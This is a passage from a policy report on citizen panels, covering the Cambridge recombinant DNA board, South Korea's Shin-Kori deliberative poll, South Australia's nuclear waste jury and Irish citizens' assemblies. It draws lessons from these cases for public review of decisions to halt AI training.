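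The members argued in their report that scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves. They wrote that the board had never worried about the universities losing grants or good researchers because its members came from outside science. This made them independent, but it also weakened their reasoning. Losing good researchers harms a city, and a panel that ignores such harms may ask for too much safety.

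The board's charge also narrowed its review. Sullivan had directed the board towards containment and accidents, and its members treated wider philosophical issues as outside their remit. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had been almost entirely about accidental release and had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism.

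### The ordinance and its critics

The council had split 5–4 over halting the experiments, but on 7 February 1977 it voted 9–0 to make law most of the conditions the board had recommended for resuming them. Vellucci had first tried to ban the research completely. When that failed, he voted with the others but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

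The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited any experiment that needed stricter containment than P3 with EK2. It set up a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every research proposal and inspect laboratories. If the NIH relaxed the containment level for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge. Violators faced a fine of only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

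Scientists on both sides of the debate praised the board. Wald, who still opposed the research, said that it had educated itself and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought that the combination of P3 and EK2 would be safe enough even for P4 experiments. He doubted that any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites had such a rule. Scheffler quotes a complaint from David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, to the university's provost that Cambridge had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that many local biologists felt handicapped, but he thought that if safe enough organisms did not exist, the rule gave scientists a reason to create them.

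Science for the People had wanted much more public control than a review by nine people chosen by the city manager. In a statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), the group demanded a vote for every citizen on whether the work should continue, and a delay to create a political institution that would represent the public.

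In 1979 Rae Goodell, a communication scholar who had interviewed many of the participants, argued that Cambridge had already become a legend. According to Leber's summary, she argued that citizen committees were nothing new in the city, that the same scientists had simply carried on Harvard's internal argument in front of the council, and that the board lacked the technical knowledge to assess the risk. The second point is a weak objection to the board, because Sullivan had created it to judge a dispute among scientists. The third is more serious, because the board's agreement with the NIH on most things could mean either that its members understood the evidence or that they deferred to the better-known experts. Their reasoning about EK2 is the best sign of independent judgement, since they went beyond the federal rules and could explain why.

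### Rules that the city forgot

The new oversight almost disappeared within three years. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules when it passed another ordinance. By the spring of 1979 so many members had left the Biohazards Committee that it could not have enforced the rules. Scheffler found that the repeal was discovered in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in the city.

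The city then reconvened the residents' board, which found that many of the buildings near Biogen's site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers. In April 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance 8–1, with Vellucci dissenting. The committee still exists, now as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022).

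Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) credits the board's rules with helping make Cambridge a world centre of biotechnology. Some evidence supports this. Biogen's managers noted in 1980 that Cambridge had already had its fight over the technology, while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, the Genetics Institute faced so much opposition that it abandoned its chosen site. But Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, which would have drawn companies to Cambridge under many different rules. No residents came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982, but by then the company was also promising jobs and tax revenue.

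### Who paid for the delay

The experiments stopped for 215 days, from the vote of 7 July to the ordinance of 7 February. Sullivan took 30 days to appoint the board, the board took 137 to report, and the city took another 48 to turn the report into law. More than a third of the delay came from the officials, not from the residents' deliberations. The council extended the moratorium twice, first by three months, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*, and then in January by another 30 days, although Vellucci had asked for 90.

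Because the halt was already in force, the board could hold long hearings without exposing residents to the danger it was investigating, but the hearings prolonged the delay to research. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy, according to Gizmodo. If the council had let the P3 experiments continue until the board reported, the scientists would have lost no research time, but residents would have faced any risk from the experiments during those 137 days.

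The halt did fairly little harm, however, because it affected so few laboratories. Harvard did not expect to finish its P3 rooms until May or June 1977, so the January extension affected only MIT. Harvard never used the rooms for P3 experiments, because the NIH had relaxed its rules by the time the rooms were ready. A company that had to stop training a frontier model would lose far more each day.

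Citizens reviewing a ruling to halt AI training would also face a harder decision. The Cambridge board agreed with the NIH when it recommended resuming research. Citizens who wanted to lift an expert panel's halt would have to contradict the experts, possibly without seeing all the evidence. The Cambridge board had the full federal rules and could question the scientists who disputed them.

The protection was also local. Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through the council, said the city could not stop the research, and that scientists barred from their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Moving the work to Belmont would at least have protected Cambridge from a microbe that might get into its sewers, but moving a dangerous training run to another city would protect nobody, because the finished system could do harm anywhere.

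## South Korea and South Australia: citizen panels on nuclear projects

South Korea and South Australia chose their citizen panels by lottery, whereas Cambridge's city manager had picked the residents who reviewed the DNA experiments. The two nuclear decisions also involved far more money. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of 471 people whether to finish two nuclear reactors on which work had stopped, and the panel chose to finish them. In 2016 South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 whether the state should take in other countries' nuclear waste. An expert commission favoured pursuing the idea, but the jury rejected it by about two to one.

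### A halt in mid-construction

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and cancel Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. An earthquake less than 50 kilometres from the site had alarmed nearby residents. But the nuclear regulator had approved the reactors in 2016, and work was 29.5% complete, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A consortium led by the state-run utility, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), had spent 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion).

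Moon therefore promised to consult the public instead of cancelling the project outright. KHNP suspended construction in July while a government-appointed committee organised a deliberative poll. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reported that Moon undertook to follow the outcome "no matter what". The utility expected the three-month suspension to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million) for looking after the equipment and the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That total was about 6% of what the consortium had already spent, and worked out at about $1 million a day. As in Cambridge, politicians had halted work that the responsible experts allowed.

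### From 20,000 people to 471

The committee divided South Korean adults into 160 groups by region, sex and age, drew names at random from each group, and surveyed about 20,000 people. Of these, 5,981 were willing to join the panel. The committee then drew 500 of the volunteers at random, matching them to the larger sample by sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Matching by opinion, which most civic lotteries do not do, prevented either side from packing the panel by volunteering in greater numbers. 478 people came to the orientation on 16 September, and 471 stayed to the final vote.

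The panelists had about a month to study the issue, mostly at home. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, describes a 70-page briefing book in which the committee explained the process and the basics of nuclear power, and each side then argued its own case. The case for construction came first in half the copies and second in the rest. There were also 11 online lectures, and experts from both sides answered questions.

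The panel met in Cheonan from 13 to 15 October. It held four sessions, on the general arguments, safety and the environment, economics, and the final decision. In each, the two sides made presentations and the members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten. Every group then put one question to each side. The speaker had two minutes to answer, the opponent two minutes to rebut, and the speaker one more minute to reply. Many members complained that they had too little time to talk. In a group of ten, the hour averaged six minutes per member, including the time spent agreeing on questions.

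### The vote and the change of opinion

The organisers surveyed opinion four times: in the original sample, after choosing the panel, at the start of the three-day session, and at the end. In the last survey, 59.5% chose to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it for good. Kim Ji-hyung, who chaired the committee, announced the result on 20 October. In his official statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (Kim, 2017), he emphasised that the lead for resuming had grown with every survey, and that support had risen most among people in their twenties and thirties.

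But the balance between the two sides hardly moved among panel members who had taken a position. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study whose AI agents failed to reproduce the real panel's opinions, reports that these members' support for resuming was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% at the start of the three-day session and 59.2% at the end. The lead across the whole panel could still have grown if undecided members gradually made up their minds. Suppose a third of the panel was undecided at first and the rest split 57 to 43. The lead would be about 9 points of the whole panel. If the undecided members then split in the same proportion, the lead would grow to 14 points without anyone changing sides.

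The surveys cannot show how much of even this change deliberation caused. National television broadcast debates on the reactors while the panel was studying, so its members might have changed their views anyway. In *Why deliberative polling?*, Fishkin suggested interviewing a control group from the original 20,000 at the time of the final weekend. If the control group's views had changed as the panel's did, the news would be a better explanation than the panel's discussions.

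Members also voted on the future of nuclear power, which the committee had not originally planned to ask about. Kim explained that the nuclear industry had attacked the phase-out itself during the debate, so the committee could no longer avoid the subject. On this question, 53.2% wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5% wanted to keep it at its current level and 9.7% wanted to expand it. The panel's votes to finish two reactors and to reduce nuclear power overall were consistent, because the money already spent on those two was a reason to finish them but not to start others.

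The last survey also asked what the government should do to address the losing side's concerns. For the case in which construction resumed, 33.0% of members put stricter safety standards first, 27.6% more investment in renewable energy, and 25.3% a quick solution for spent fuel. In their own words, 74 members asked for action against corruption in the industry and more openness about how it was run, and 59 asked for measures to protect or compensate people living near the plants. Like the Cambridge board, the panel let the work continue and attached conditions. A citizens' panel reviewing a halt to AI training could also choose between two outcomes and then set conditions for whichever one wins.

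### What a sample of 471 can show

If the panel is treated as a simple random sample, a standard formula gives the uncertainty that comes from the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.595 and *n* = 471, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, so the range is 55.1% to 63.9%, all of it above half. If an informed public had been evenly divided, fewer than one in ten thousand random panels of this size would have produced such a large majority for resuming. The committee calculated a smaller margin, 3.6 points, because it accounted for the panel's make-up by sex and age, which reduces sampling error.

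The committee had announced beforehand that it would recommend the majority's choice if the gap between the two sides exceeded the sampling error. This was sensible, because nobody could then accuse it of choosing a threshold to suit the result. But Kim compared the 19-point gap with a margin of 3.6 points, which appears to be the margin on each side's share. Each person who switches sides changes the gap by two votes, so the margin on the gap is twice as large, or 7.2 points. The result easily exceeded both margins. But a 5-point gap would have passed the test as Kim described it and failed the correct one, and the country would have gone ahead with the reactors on a result that might have been due to chance.

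The majority for reducing nuclear power was much less secure. Reduction received 53.2% of the vote, with a margin of error of 3.6 points, so support among an informed public could have been anywhere from 49.6% to 56.8%, and might not have reached a majority. Reduction was still clearly the most popular of the three options.

None of these margins accounts for differences between people who volunteer and people who do not. Only about 30% of those surveyed were willing to take part. If 46% of the rest had supported resumption after the same month of study, an informed public would have been evenly split. A difference that large seems unlikely, since the committee had matched the panel to the wider sample's opinions and the balance then moved by only two points, but it cannot be ruled out from the sampling error alone.

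The panel's vote is an estimate of what South Koreans would have chosen after reading the same booklet and hearing the same speakers, so it can be no better than the booklet and the speakers. It does not show what the country thought at the time, when ordinary polls had the two sides roughly level, or whether the reactors were safe.

### Disputes over the evidence

Supporters and opponents of construction had agreed that if they could not settle a disputed claim in the booklet, the objection would appear as a footnote. On 28 September the Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which supported construction, complained that the opponents had broken this agreement. The supporters had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter. According to the society, the opponents accepted two and footnoted five, and twelve false claims went to the panel unmarked. The committee had asked nuclear experts to check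 the figures in both chapters, but nobody checked the claims that did not involve numbers.

The two sides also disputed who could speak. On 20 September the committee, at the opponents' request, asked the government to stop KHNP and state-funded research institutes from campaigning for construction. The supporters' delegation protested in a Korean Nuclear Society press release that the government itself was still promoting the phase-out. The concern that a state utility would use its budget to win a public vote was reasonable, but many of the people who understood the reactors best worked for these organisations. A panel on AI would have the same difficulty, because the developer's staff know most about the model and also gain most if training resumes. An organiser could limit their public campaigning and still require them to answer the panel's questions.

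In a statement published by the Korean Nuclear Society, the industry expressed regret about unverified data and limits on experts' participation, even though it had won. Supporters of the phase-out also had complaints. One objected in The Dissolve's *nuclear twins born out of a wrong question* that a government committed to abandoning nuclear power would end up with more reactors.

People near the site perhaps had the strongest complaint. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) lists too little time and too little consideration of local residents among the poll's faults. Local residents are almost bound to have little influence on a panel chosen to match the national population. Ulsan has about a fiftieth of the country's people, so a proportionate panel would include nine or ten of them, and members living hundreds of kilometres from the reactors could easily outvote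 them.

### What Moon did with the verdict

Moon accepted the verdict on 22 October, a week after the panel voted. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he asked supporters of the pledge to cancel the reactors to respect the result. Environmental groups said they respected it, and stressed the 53.2% who wanted less nuclear power. Opposition parties demanded an apology for the money wasted on the suspension. They had a point, since the suspension cost the country 100 billion won and it ended up with the reactors it was already building. But it also got a decision that the president, most of the industry and the main environmental groups said they would respect.

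The government also set up a group of ordinary citizens to observe the construction. The group began in 2018 and was still operating five years later, as Kim Yong-woo reported for *Asia Economy*. The recommendation to reduce nuclear power was less durable. Moon ruled out new reactors, but a later government approved two more, according to World Nuclear News' *Site work for Shin Hanul 3 and 4 set to start*. Moon's promise had covered one decision that the president could carry out within days, but it could not bind later presidents to a policy that would take decades. A citizens' panel that set a trigger for AI halts would face the same problem, because its trigger would have to survive changes of government before anyone applied it.

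### A store for the world's nuclear waste

The South Australian plan came from a royal commission, an official inquiry that reported in May 2016 and saw an opportunity to store other countries' used nuclear fuel deep underground. It forecast revenue of A$257 billion over 120 years and costs of A$145 billion, a surplus of more than A$100 billion for a state of 1.7 million people. The store would have taken 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste, according to *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, an article in The Ecologist by an opponent of the plan.

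The premier, Jay Weatherill, advocated deliberative democracy and wanted citizens to consider the commission's findings before the government decided. The newDemocracy Foundation, a nonprofit that designs such processes, proposed two juries. For the smaller one, it wrote to 25,000 randomly chosen households, according to Participedia. About 50 people met over two weekends in June and July to work out which parts of the commission's report the whole state needed to discuss. The government then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. The larger jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November. It had 328 members by newDemocracy's count, though press reports gave the number as 350.

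The large jury had to say "under what circumstances, if any," South Australia could pursue storing and disposing of other countries' nuclear waste. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reported that the jury heard more than 100 witnesses. On 6 November it gave the premier a 50-page report in which two-thirds of the members opposed the plan under any circumstances. If we treat the jury as a simple random sample, the margin of error on that share is about 5 points, so chance in selecting jurors does not explain the result.

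The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists the jury's reasons as economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal people. The economic objection challenged the commission's forecasts, which nobody could check against experience because no country ran a comparable business. Trust was partly a question of whether the state could manage such a project for more than a century. Consent was not a technical matter, since a geologist can say whether rock will contain the waste for thousands of years but not whether the traditional owners of the land must agree to its storage there.

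### Witnesses, framing and red dots

The most detailed account of what went wrong comes from the organisers, in Carson's *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*. Carson was newDemocracy's research director and so had an interest in defending the method, but still concedes a good deal.

Even before the process began, critics suspected that the juries were meant to manufacture consent, because the royal commissioner, Kevin Scarce, had said the project would need "social consent". One of the organisers denied this in InDaily's *Nuclear jury about the big picture, not manufacturing consent* (2016), saying the aim was to find out whether consent existed. But a government agency then distributed publicity that Carson considers one-sided. Jurors showed it to the facilitators as proof that the government had already decided, and Carson grants that it made the suspicion plausible.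 Some jurors also suspected newDemocracy's founder of having energy interests. According to Carson, the founder's family company had once invested in solar power, which would have been a motive to oppose the store. The organisers chose not to correct the rumour because they feared seeming to interfere, and were still unsure afterwards whether that was right.

The evidence sessions had their own problems. On the opening day, speakers mostly defended how the royal commission had done its work and spent less time on what the state would build, a concrete bunker the size of a stadium several hundred metres underground, or on how much radiation would reach the surface. There were more than 100 witnesses, and six eight-hour days would have allowed each of them less than half an hour, even with no time for discussion or writing. Either the witnesses were brief or each juror heard only some of them.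 Witnesses in Cambridge had far longer. Sessions also ran late on the fifth day, which left less time for drafting the report.

Some jurors then began to wear red dots on their name tags to signal that they would vote no. The organisers received about 30 comments from people who felt intimidated. Carson objects that wearing a dot was like wearing a "guilty" badge on a criminal jury, since it showed other jurors that no argument would change the wearer's mind. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, complained in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that the jury was not really random because it gave extra weight to people who had opted in.

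Activists probably did not decide the result by their own votes. Carson estimates that about 5% of the recruits, or roughly 16 people, held strong views, much the same share as in the wider population. Two-thirds of the 328 jurors, about 219, were opposed, against 109 on the other side, so the organisers would have had to remove some 110 opponents to produce a tie. The red dots could have made such a difference only by swaying or silencing many other jurors. The secret final survey used in deliberative polls would have reduced that risk, but the jurors would not have produced a shared report giving their reasons.

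Only four of the 328 jurors were Indigenous, as far as the organisers could tell. Aboriginal people make up about 2% of the state's population, so a proportional jury would have had six or seven. Even then, they would have had little voting power, although their consent mattered most to the jury. The jury seems to have handled this better than the Korean panel handled Ulsan, because it treated Aboriginal people's objections as a reason in itself rather than just counting the votes of its few Indigenous members.

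Carson thinks a project of this size needed about two years. The state was losing jobs and the government wanted an answer before the next election, so it allowed six months. With hindsight, the organisers would have held seven juries of 40 to 50 people in different places and then brought them together.

### From "not over" to "dead"

Premier Weatherill had never promised to follow the jury. The newDemocracy Foundation's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement* describes the jury's purpose as a "gateway decision" on whether there was broad enough consent to continue. After the verdict, he said the debate was not over and the government had to consider all the community's views, and then he proposed a referendum. But the Liberal opposition had turned against the plan within a week of the verdict. Indymedia linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?* reports that a Greens member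 of the upper house pointed out that a referendum would need four votes from the Liberals or four from the smaller parties and independents, and that the government had neither.

In 2017 Premier Weatherill called the plan "dead" and said a Labor government would not pursue it, Indymedia linksunten reported. The jury had no power to block the plan, but its verdict gave the other parties a good reason to withdraw, and the government could not proceed without them. This makes advice to refuse easier to enforce than advice to act. If Moon had ignored the Korean panel and refused to build the reactors, its members would have had no comparable way to get them built.

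### Why the panels reached opposite answers

The Korean panel had to choose between finishing and abandoning two partly built reactors of a familiar kind, and either choice had drawbacks. South Australia's jurors were considering an industry that had no site or customers and would last for over a century. Refusing it left them no worse off, so an unsure juror could safely say no. The wording of the South Australian question may also have mattered, since "under what circumstances, if any" invited jurors to reject the whole idea instead of comparing it with an alternative.

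Anyone who asked citizens to review an AI halt would face the same choice. A panel asked whether a particular model's training should resume under stated safeguards would be in roughly the same position as the Korean panel, with large sums already spent. A panel asked under what circumstances, if any, developers should build more powerful systems would be closer to the South Australian panel's position, and would probably be more likely to refuse.

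Because of Moon's promise, the Korean panel's members also knew that their vote would decide the matter, and the builders knew roughly when they would have an answer. Weatherill kept the decision open, which was more cautious constitutionally but left jurors unsure whether the government would listen to them. A halt ruling would need a promise closer to Moon's, because a developer paying for idle computers would want to know that the panel's answer was final.

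Both panels voted against what their conveners seemed to want. Moon had campaigned to cancel the reactors, and critics said that stopping work before the deliberation put pressure on the panel to end it permanently. The panel voted to resume work anyway, so the alleged bias cannot explain the verdict. In South Australia, the suspected bias favoured the store, which the jury rejected. This is good evidence that a convener cannot simply dictate the result. But distrust can also distort a verdict by leading people to reject a proposal because they suspect the government is promoting it. The South Australian vote was partly a judgement on the government. A government that had spent years promoting AI would run the same risk if it asked citizens to approve a return to training, even if the technical case were sound.

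The Korean panel revived a reactor project that the regulator's experts had already approved. The South Australian panel overruled an expert commission, but in favor of more caution. Neither these panels nor the Cambridge board allowed a project to continue after the responsible safety experts had judged it too dangerous.

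## Ireland: citizens' assemblies followed by referendums

Only a referendum can change Ireland's constitution, so voters make the final decision there, whereas in South Korea and South Australia the head of government decided what to do with the panel's verdict. An Irish assembly that wants a constitutional change can at most help to get a question onto the ballot. This process led to the best-known successes of any citizens' assembly, on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion in 2018, but also to two heavy defeats in March 2024.

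### From parliament to the ballot paper

The process starts in the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, which passes a resolution setting the assembly's questions. The assembly's members vote by ballot and report to parliament, where a cross-party committee examines their recommendations. The government then decides whether to hold a referendum and drafts the wording. If parliament passes the amendment bill, voters accept or reject it. Recommendations that require only an ordinary law do not need a referendum. The government promises only to respond to the assembly's report, so a proposal can be changed or dropped at every later stage.

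Ireland first tried this with the Constitutional Convention of 2012–14, which had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman. Politicians who have heard the evidence can defend the recommendations in parliament later, but they are also practised speakers who may dominate discussions with newcomers. Two of the convention's proposals went to the voters on 22 May 2015. Same-sex marriage passed by 62% to 38%. A proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents from 35 to 21 lost by 73% to 27%, so the convention's backing did not guarantee voters' approval. The convention also recommended lowering the voting age to 16, but the government never held a referendum on that.

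### Abortion, 2016–18

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution by two to one. It recognised the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to life of the mother" (quoted in Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*). In practice it banned almost all abortions. Opinion began to shift within a decade, but the referendum campaigns had been so bitter that successive governments avoided the subject. According to *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020), the issue returned during the coalition talks of 2016, when at least one independent member of parliament made a referendum a condition of joining the government. The government set up a Citizens' Assembly instead of calling a vote straight away.

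The assembly had 99 citizens and a Supreme Court judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. This time there were no politicians, and Participedia suggests that leaving them out was probably a condition for getting abortion onto the agenda. A polling company recruited the citizens door to door, filling targets for sex, age, social class and region. This method is looser than drawing names from an official list, because it depends on who is at home and which doors the recruiter chooses.

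After an opening meeting in October 2016, the members spent five weekends on abortion. They heard medical, legal and ethical experts as well as campaigners on both sides, and they voted on 22 and 23 April 2017. A large majority first rejected keeping the amendment as it was. A much smaller majority then chose to replace it with a clause allowing parliament to legislate, rather than delete it. Finally, the members voted 64% to 36% that the law should permit abortion in early pregnancy without restriction as to reasons.

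The assembly's recommendations surprised many politicians and commentators, some of whom doubted that its members were typical of the country. The parliamentary committee nevertheless reached a similar position. According to the Oireachtas, its report concluded that the article should be repealed, with nothing in its place. The government instead chose a replacement clause, which was closer to what the assembly had asked for. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved it on a turnout of 64%. Parliament then passed a law allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

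| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly meets, from 15 October 2016 | 23 April 2017 | 190 |
| Assembly's report written and published | 29 June 2017 | 67 |
| Parliamentary committee reports | 20 December 2017 | 174 |
| Government drafts the amendment and voters approve it | 25 May 2018 | 156 |
| Parliament passes the law and the president signs it | 20 December 2018 | 209 |
| **Total** | | **796** |

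The process therefore took two years and two months from the first meeting to a signed law, which came into force on 1 January 2019. The citizens' meetings took up less than a quarter of that time. Even if the assembly had finished in a single weekend, the later stages would still have taken 606 days.

### Did the assembly predict the result?

The assembly's vote and the referendum were on different questions. In the assembly, 64% wanted abortion without restriction in early pregnancy, whereas the referendum was only on whether parliament should be free to legislate. Before the count, the Gazette remarked that the assembly's 64–36 vote was similar to the predicted referendum result, and Elkink and colleagues also conclude that the assembly and the committee were "quite representative of voters". Voters answered a question much closer to the assembly's in an exit poll that RTÉ, the state broadcaster,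 commissioned with four universities. RTÉ reported that just 52% favoured abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The gap is 12 percentage points. For a random sample of 99 people, the margin of error on a 64% vote is about 9 points, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Perhaps the door-to-door recruiters found a slightly liberal group, or perhaps five weekends of evidence changed the members' views more than a public campaign changed everyone else's. The second explanation would not discredit the assembly, since deliberation is partly meant to change minds, but it would mean that an assembly's verdict can go further than the public's. Irish voters could approve the general change while disagreeing about the details, which is easy to miss because the two headline figures are so close.

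### What voters knew about it

The exit poll also gives the best evidence of whether people outside the assembly knew about it. *Thirty-sixth Amendment to the Constitution Exit Poll* (McShane, 2018) reports that 66% of voters had heard of the assembly, including 68% of those who voted Yes and 61% of those who voted No. Of those who had heard of it, 70% (about 46% of all voters) knew that randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion there. Random selection was supposed to make the assembly trustworthy.

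People who had heard of the assembly rated their trust in it at 6.5 out of 10 on average, while voters as a whole rated most politicians at 4.2. No voters gave the assembly 5.4, although it had recommended the change they opposed, and gave politicians 3.8. This is a fairly encouraging sign that a panel of citizens can win respect from the losing side.

It is harder to show that the assembly changed votes. Elkink and colleagues analysed three factual questions about the assembly from the exit poll. Each correct answer went with about 41% higher odds of a Yes vote, after allowing for age, religion, party and the voter's own view of abortion. For a voter otherwise equally likely to vote either way, one more correct answer would go with a 59% chance of voting Yes, or about 54% if unanswered questions were counted as wrong. Trust in the assembly made no detectable difference.

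This does not establish that learning about the assembly persuaded anyone. People who follow politics closely would know more about it, and the researchers could not control for general political knowledge because the pollsters had put those questions to a different group of voters. The knowledge score may also partly measure distrust of the assembly, because one of its three questions asked whether the assembly had included only people who favoured repeal. The correct answer was no, but a voter who distrusted the assembly might well say yes, and 21% of the No voters who had heard of it did.

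Only 1% of voters said they had decided how to vote following the assembly. 75% said they had always known, 12% named the referendum campaign and 8% the death of Savita Halappanavar, whose doctors had refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. Religion and age mattered far more than the assembly. Among weekly churchgoers, 38% voted Yes, compared with 83% of everyone else. The assembly's main influence was probably on politicians, who had avoided the question for years and now had a group of ordinary citizens telling them that the country was ready for it.

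Some political scientists think that assemblies also help voters choose well. Suiter and Reidy compared three Irish referendums and found that votes matched voters' core values more closely when a deliberative phase had come first. *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (Suiter, 2018) claims that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion votes. But both campaigns were long and intense, and most people already had a view on the subject. Referendums on more obscure questions would be a better test, and Ireland held two in 2024.

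### The referendums lost in March 2024

A later citizens' assembly, on gender equality, finished in 2021. The constitution still referred to a woman's "life within the home" and said that economic necessity should not force mothers to work outside it. The assembly wanted to replace this with a duty on the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community. It also wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage and to refer explicitly to gender equality.

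A parliamentary committee proposed wording that kept the stronger duty to support care, but the government did not use it. The government's amendment recognised the care that family members give one another and said that the state "shall strive" to support it. This weakened the duty and left out care in the wider community, which mattered especially to disabled people who did not want to depend on relatives. The family amendment was closer to the assembly's aim, but it extended protection to "durable relationships" without defining them. The explicit reference to gender equality was not on the ballot.

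On 8 March 2024, voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% to 32.3% and the care amendment by 73.9% to 26.1%. Turnout was 44%. The electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, had interviewers question 3,557 people as they left the polling stations. Its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025) found that 47% knew there had been an assembly on gender equality, almost the same as the 46% who knew in 2018 that randomly chosen citizens had discussed abortion. The questions were not identical, but it seems unlikely that the abortion proposal passed and the other two failed because fewer people had heard of the gender equality assembly.

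Only 37% of voters rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10. This figure may not be comparable with the 90% claimed for the earlier votes, but it shows that holding an assembly three years earlier had not been enough to inform the public.

The survey partly supports blaming the government's redrafting for the result. Among those who voted No to the family amendment, 27% found the wording unsatisfactory or vague. If all of them had voted Yes to a better text, the amendment would have passed with about 50.6%. On care, 12% of No voters objected to the wording and 8% feared that the state would escape its responsibilities. Winning over both groups would have raised the Yes vote only to about 41%. Another quarter of No voters complained of a lack of clarity or information, which better drafting or a better campaign might have reduced. These estimates are rough because An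 Coimisiún Toghcháin found that No voters were more likely to refuse an interview, and those who refused may have had different reasons for voting No.

The assembly's own wording might therefore have lost too, but nobody can be sure because voters never saw it. A serious weakness of the Irish sequence is that the government can rewrite a proposal that carries the citizens' name, so the public votes on something the citizens did not recommend.

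### Recommendations left on the shelf

Governments have found it easier to ignore recommendations that do not lead to a referendum. The Citizens’ Assembly of 2016–18 devoted its third report to climate change, and its members supported higher carbon taxes, including one on farm emissions. Later governments raised the carbon tax but left farm emissions untaxed. Farmers are well organised and would have borne the cost immediately, while the assembly had disbanded and could not argue for the tax.

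Drug policy has moved slowly too. In 2023 an assembly recommended treating possession of drugs for personal use mainly as a health matter rather than a criminal one. In June 2026 The Irish Times was still asking, *Is decriminalisation of drug possession on the way?* (2026).

Irish politicians still favour assemblies, though. On 9 June 2026 parliament's committee on AI recommended one on artificial intelligence. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from one of the governing parties, quotes the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, as saying that AI would transform every sector of the economy and could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. The assembly would consider the very broad question of how the country should deal with this transformation, and nothing in the statement suggests that members would discuss when to stop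 training a dangerous system.

### What a halt procedure could borrow

A regulator that has just learned that a model is dangerous cannot wait 796 days, or even the 190 days that the assembly alone took. While Ireland deliberated, the old ban stayed in force, and the women whom the change would help still had to travel to England for abortions or order pills online.

The Irish sequence is better suited to setting the halt trigger in advance, because that decision, like the one on abortion, depends largely on values. A referendum would also give the trigger the consent of millions of people who had not sat on the panel, which partly answers the objection that assemblies bypass the wider public. A later government would find it much harder to discard a trigger that voters had approved than one that a panel had only recommended. In South Korea, a later government discarded a panel's advice to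 reduce nuclear power.

A trigger that is hard to discard is also hard to update, and AI capabilities change far faster than constitutions. The abortion amendment suggests a solution. Voters only gave parliament the power to legislate, and the 12-week limit went into an ordinary law that parliament can amend. The government published a draft of that law before the vote, so people knew roughly what they were agreeing to. For AI, voters could approve the level of harm at which training must stop, and experts could keep revising the tests that show whether a model has reached it. But each revision might also change the level of harm without voters noticing.

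The drafting problem of 2024 would be worse for a halt trigger, because fewer voters could spot a difference between the assembly's recommendation and the bill. Suppose an assembly said that developers must stop when a model passes a certain point, but the bill said only that the regulator "may consider" stopping them. The rule would be presented as the citizens' own but have very little force. A fairly cheap safeguard would be to recall the members for a weekend to say publicly whether the final text still matched their recommendation. They would not need a veto, because opponents would have a strong argument against the bill if the members said it did not match.

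The Irish model ends in a referendum, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no national referendums. An assembly there would have to rely on Congress to adopt its trigger. An Irish vote would bind developers only in Ireland.

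## France and Britain: national climate assemblies

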